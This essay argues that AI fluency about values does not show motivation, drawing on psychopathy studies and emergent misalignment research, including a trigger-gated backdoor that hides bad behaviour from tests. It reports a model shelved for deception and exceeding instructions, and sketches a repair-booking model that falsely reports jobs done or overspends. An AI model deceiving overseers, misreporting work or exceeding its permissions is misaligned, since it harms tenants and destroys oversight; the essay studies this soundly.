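In a comment on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Yudkowsky wrote that he had never thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people approve of. He had stressed the complexity of human values because designers have to give the AI those values as its own preferences, which is harder to do with complex values than with simple ones.

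| Question | Barnett | MIRI's researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Would a superintelligence understand human values? | Yes, and MIRI never denied it | Yes |
| Does understanding values make an AI care about them? | No, and he doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares | No |
| Did AI get good at language surprisingly early? | Yes | Yes, and Bensinger says that he and Yudkowsky did not predict it |
| Can people consult a model about what is good? | Yes, about as well as they could consult an ordinary person, though some of the problem remains | They don't dispute that its answers show common sense |
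| Does that make it easier to build a safe AI? | Yes, because designers now have something worth aiming the AI at | Very little, because the hard part is the aiming |

One critic compared consulting GPT-4 to programming an AI to dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers what is good. That program would also be short, but nobody thinks it would make a superintelligence safe. Other commenters replied that a stranger on the phone would lack context and could not keep up with the AI, while a language model can be part of the planning system.

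Their reply is reasonable, but it requires the model's judgments to stay accurate when a planner searches for plans that score well. A search through thousands of plans tends to find the ones the model overrates. GPT-4o-mini, for instance, approved of campaigns to free prisoners whether or not they were guilty, so a planner that relied on its ratings would gain nothing by checking for guilt.

Barnett makes a good case that one part of the problem has become easier. But both sides accept that a model could give excellent verdicts without acting on them, and their debate contains little evidence about how often that happens.

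### People who know the rules

Psychopathy is a personality disorder that involves callousness, manipulation, poor self-control, and little guilt or empathy. If anyone understands human values without being motivated to act on them, people with this disorder are the obvious candidates.

Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010), in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, tested 14 psychopathic offenders and 23 other offenders from a Dutch forensic psychiatric centre, and 35 men who were not offenders. The men answered 21 dilemmas about harming someone for a greater benefit. In seven, the harm was impersonal, such as flipping a switch so that a runaway trolley kills one person instead of five. In the other 14, it was personal, such as pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. All three groups were more willing to do impersonal harm, and answers did not differ reliably between the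 groups. In a separate test, stress raised levels of the hormone cortisol in the other two groups but not significantly in the psychopathic offenders. The psychopathic offenders had given ordinary answers despite unusually flat emotional reactions.

The conclusion in the title is stronger than the evidence for it. With only 14 psychopathic offenders, the study could easily have missed a difference, and on four of the dilemmas they said yes noticeably more often than the other men. The researchers also asked "Would you" do it, which is a question about conduct rather than right and wrong. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* separated the two questions in a study of 102 students. Psychopathic traits predicted what the students said they would do but not what they judged acceptable, which is better support for the idea that psychopaths know right from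 wrong but don't care.

Other researchers have tested whether psychopathic offenders can tell moral rules from conventions. Hitting a waiter is wrong whatever the restaurant's rules, but wearing pyjamas to dinner is wrong only if someone objects. In the 1990s James Blair found that psychopathic prisoners tended to call both kinds of act wrong regardless of the rules. He suspected they wanted to seem reformed so they would be released sooner.

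Aharoni and colleagues (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, removed that incentive. They told 109 prisoners that exactly half of the acts on a list were wrong regardless of the rules, and asked them to pick which half. A prisoner's total psychopathy score did not predict how well he did.

Levy (2013), in *Psychopaths and blame*, objects that this change turned a test of the prisoners' own views into a test of whether they could predict other people's. An anthropologist can learn which acts a community calls wrong without agreeing that any of them are. Levy adds that intelligence explained 54 per cent of the variation in scores, and that prisoners with the most marked emotional deficits did worse. He thinks psychopaths may know the rules without believing that causing distress is wrong, in which case they lack some moral knowledge as well as motivation.

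Levy's objection applies even better to language models. A model learns to predict what people write and then to give answers that raters prefer, so its training is practice at the anthropologist's task. One would expect that training to produce a high score on a test of moral knowledge, whatever else it did to the model.

*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies covering 4,376 participants. Psychopathy had a correlation of 0.16 with unusual choices in dilemmas like the trolley cases and 0.10 with less developed moral reasoning. Even the larger correlation accounts for less than 3 per cent of the variation between people.

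These tests may have missed some of psychopathy's effects on moral judgement. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that standard dilemmas test abstract principles, which people can apply without feeling anything, and reports that psychopathy does affect judgements about causing emotional distress. *Beyond Trolleyology* reviews research that measures concern for consequences separately from concern for moral norms, and finds that people high in psychopathy are reliably less sensitive to moral norms.

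Psychopathy is therefore not a pure case of knowledge without motivation. But the differences in moral judgement are mostly small, and the disorder is clearly linked to bad conduct. In *Psychopathy and Economic Behavior Among Prison Inmates*, prisoners who didn't cooperate or didn't return another player's trust had higher psychopathy scores than those who did. A moral questionnaire would be a poor way to identify these prisoners.

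### What models say and what they do

*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) compared the values six models stated with the actions they chose in a range of cultures and social situations. The actions often didn't match the stated values, and the size of the gap depended on the value, the culture and the topic.

*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) had models write dialogue for 4,941 scenarios instead of choosing from a list. The models stated their values, reasoned about the situation, and wrote what they would say in it. The dialogue often departed from the stated values, even when the model had reasoned about them first. Checking and rewriting the finished dialogue worked better than correcting the reasoning, which suggests that the reasoning only weakly influenced what the model wrote next.

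Some of this gap may have little to do with motivation. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that a model's moral verdicts often change with the form of the question, so it will look inconsistent whether or not anything guides its behavior. The "actions" in both studies were also only text and had no consequences for anyone.

Emergent misalignment is stronger evidence. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. The trained model then said that AI should enslave humans and gave harmful advice in conversations unrelated to code. About a fifth of its answers to a set of selected questions were of this kind, while the original model gave none. It seems unlikely that training on faulty code made the model forget what people value, so its behavior seems to have changed while its knowledge stayed much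 the same.

In one variation of the experiment, the user in the training examples asked for insecure code to teach a security class, and training on the same code did not have the broader effect. The model in the original experiment had apparently learned something about the assistant's intentions as well as its coding style. In another variation, the researchers trained a model to write insecure code only when a certain trigger appeared in the request. It behaved badly on other tasks only when the trigger was present, so tests without the trigger would not have revealed the problem.

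OpenAI had a similar problem with GPT-6.1 Astra. In September 2026, it confirmed that it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model was more prone to deception than earlier ones and more likely to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). OpenAI had planned to release it in October and expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

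Nobody has suggested that GPT-6.1 Astra failed because it didn't know what lying was. Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision, but that a private company should not make it.

### Why Keller's fluency was better evidence

Fluent talk about kindness is evidence of good will only if people or models without good will are less likely to produce it. Suppose 99 in 100 well-meaning models would pass an interview about values, and so would 98 in 100 indifferent ones. If we initially thought a model was equally likely to be either, then after it passed we should be only about 50.3 per cent confident that it means well. These figures are invented, but training on people's ratings brings the real pass rates closer together, because a caring answer gets the same score whether or not the model would act on it.

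Helen Keller became fluent through a process that usually also teaches a child to care about people. She got hungry, was easily hurt, and depended on her family for nearly everything. She learned the word "love" from someone who had an arm round her and whose affection she wanted. When she was unkind, she had to go on living with the people she had upset.

In her autobiography, Keller recalls smashing a doll shortly before the episode at the pump and feeling no regret. When she came back to the house, she remembered the doll, felt her way to the pieces, and tried to put them together. Then she cried, and she writes that this was the first time she had felt sorrow for something she had done. The story is as neat as her other recollections of that day. But her family didn't have to rely on her account of her feelings, since they could see how she treated them over the years.

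The men in Cima's study had also been hungry and dependent as children, and they had grown up among other people. A shared human life therefore makes good will likely but not certain, and people can reasonably assume it in a child who talks as Keller did until her conduct suggests otherwise. A model has no such childhood, and the training that made it fluent gives people much weaker grounds for assuming good will.

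### The case that training instils values too

Some researchers think that a model's early understanding of values makes good motivation more likely. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* accepts that a model could know what "honesty" means without being motivated by it. But developers need current models to understand "helpfulness", "harmlessness" and "honesty" at a very early stage, so training can build on those concepts. By contrast, natural selection could not have made early humans want to spread their genes, because they had no concept of a gene. If this is right, MIRI's comparison with contraception is misleading.

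One commenter on Barnett's post asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and doesn't have them. Another, Vojta Kovarik, disagreed with Barnett but granted that current language models do care about people's preferences. He thought the problem was always to make powerful AIs care robustly, meaning that they care about nothing that conflicts with those preferences, apply them properly in new situations, and don't abandon them under much greater pressure to succeed. He said he would become more optimistic if developers could make models that users cannot trick into breaking their rules, without adding filters on inputs or outputs.

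Models mostly do what users intend, which is evidence for this view. Emergent misalignment also supports it. If training on a few thousand examples of careless coding can give a model a generally bad character, then training on good conduct may also affect behavior well beyond its examples. Researchers at OpenAI later found that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore a model that had become misaligned in this way.

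The same results also suggest that such a character is easy to change. A disposition that 6,000 coding examples can overturn is not yet the robust kind that Kovarik describes. So models probably have more than knowledge of values, but each model has to be tested to find out how far its motivation extends.

### Four checks before trusting a model

Suppose a landlord wants a model to manage repairs in a large block of flats. It will read tenants' messages, book plumbers and electricians within a budget, and tell tenants what has been done. The landlord wants to know whether the model will be honest with the tenants.

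She could begin by testing what the model infers about new cases. If she asks whether it is wrong to lie to a tenant, the model can repeat what it has read, so she should invent an arrangement that nobody has written about, as researchers did when they told blind adults about green gems on a remote island. Suppose tenants hang a blue tag on the door when they agree to wait for a repair, and a child has moved a neighbour's tag to Mrs Ortiz's door. If asked whether it may tell Mrs Ortiz that she agreed to wait, the model should say no. It should say yes if Mrs Ortiz hung up the tag herself and forgot.

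The next test changes the wording, because a correct answer may depend on a familiar phrase. The model's verdict should stay the same when the plumber tells the story instead of the tenant, but it should change when a single letter changes the meaning. Telling Mrs Ortiz that the boiler is safe is honest if the plumber's note reads "now safe", but a dangerous lie if it reads "not safe". The landlord needs both kinds of rewording, because a model that ignores small details would easily pass the first.

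So far she has tested only the model's knowledge. To test how it acts, she can give it a copy of the booking system, set it a target of closing every job by the weekend, and then have the plumber cancel on Friday afternoon. An honest model tells Mrs Ortiz about the delay and reports that it missed the target. A worse one marks the job as done, claims that the plumber came while Mrs Ortiz was out, or uses the landlord's account to approve a more expensive plumber. She should also ask the model beforehand what it ought to do if this happens, so that she can compare its answer with what it does.

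Even a perfect result could mislead the landlord, because the model may identify the cancelled plumber and tight deadline as a test. Blair's prisoners apparently adjusted their answers to suit an audience that could affect their release. Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models could often distinguish evaluations from ordinary use, though not as well as people could. The landlord therefore needs to see what the model does when nothing indicates that anyone is checking. She can pick finished jobs at random from its normal work, keeping the selection hidden from the model, and phone the tenants to ask whether the repairs were done.

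She will need to make a lot of calls. If the model lies about one job in every hundred, a random check of 300 jobs will miss every lie about one time in twenty. The result also applies only to jobs like the ones she checked. If she later lets the model hold tenants' deposits, hundreds of honest reports about boilers will be weak evidence of whether it will be honest about the money.
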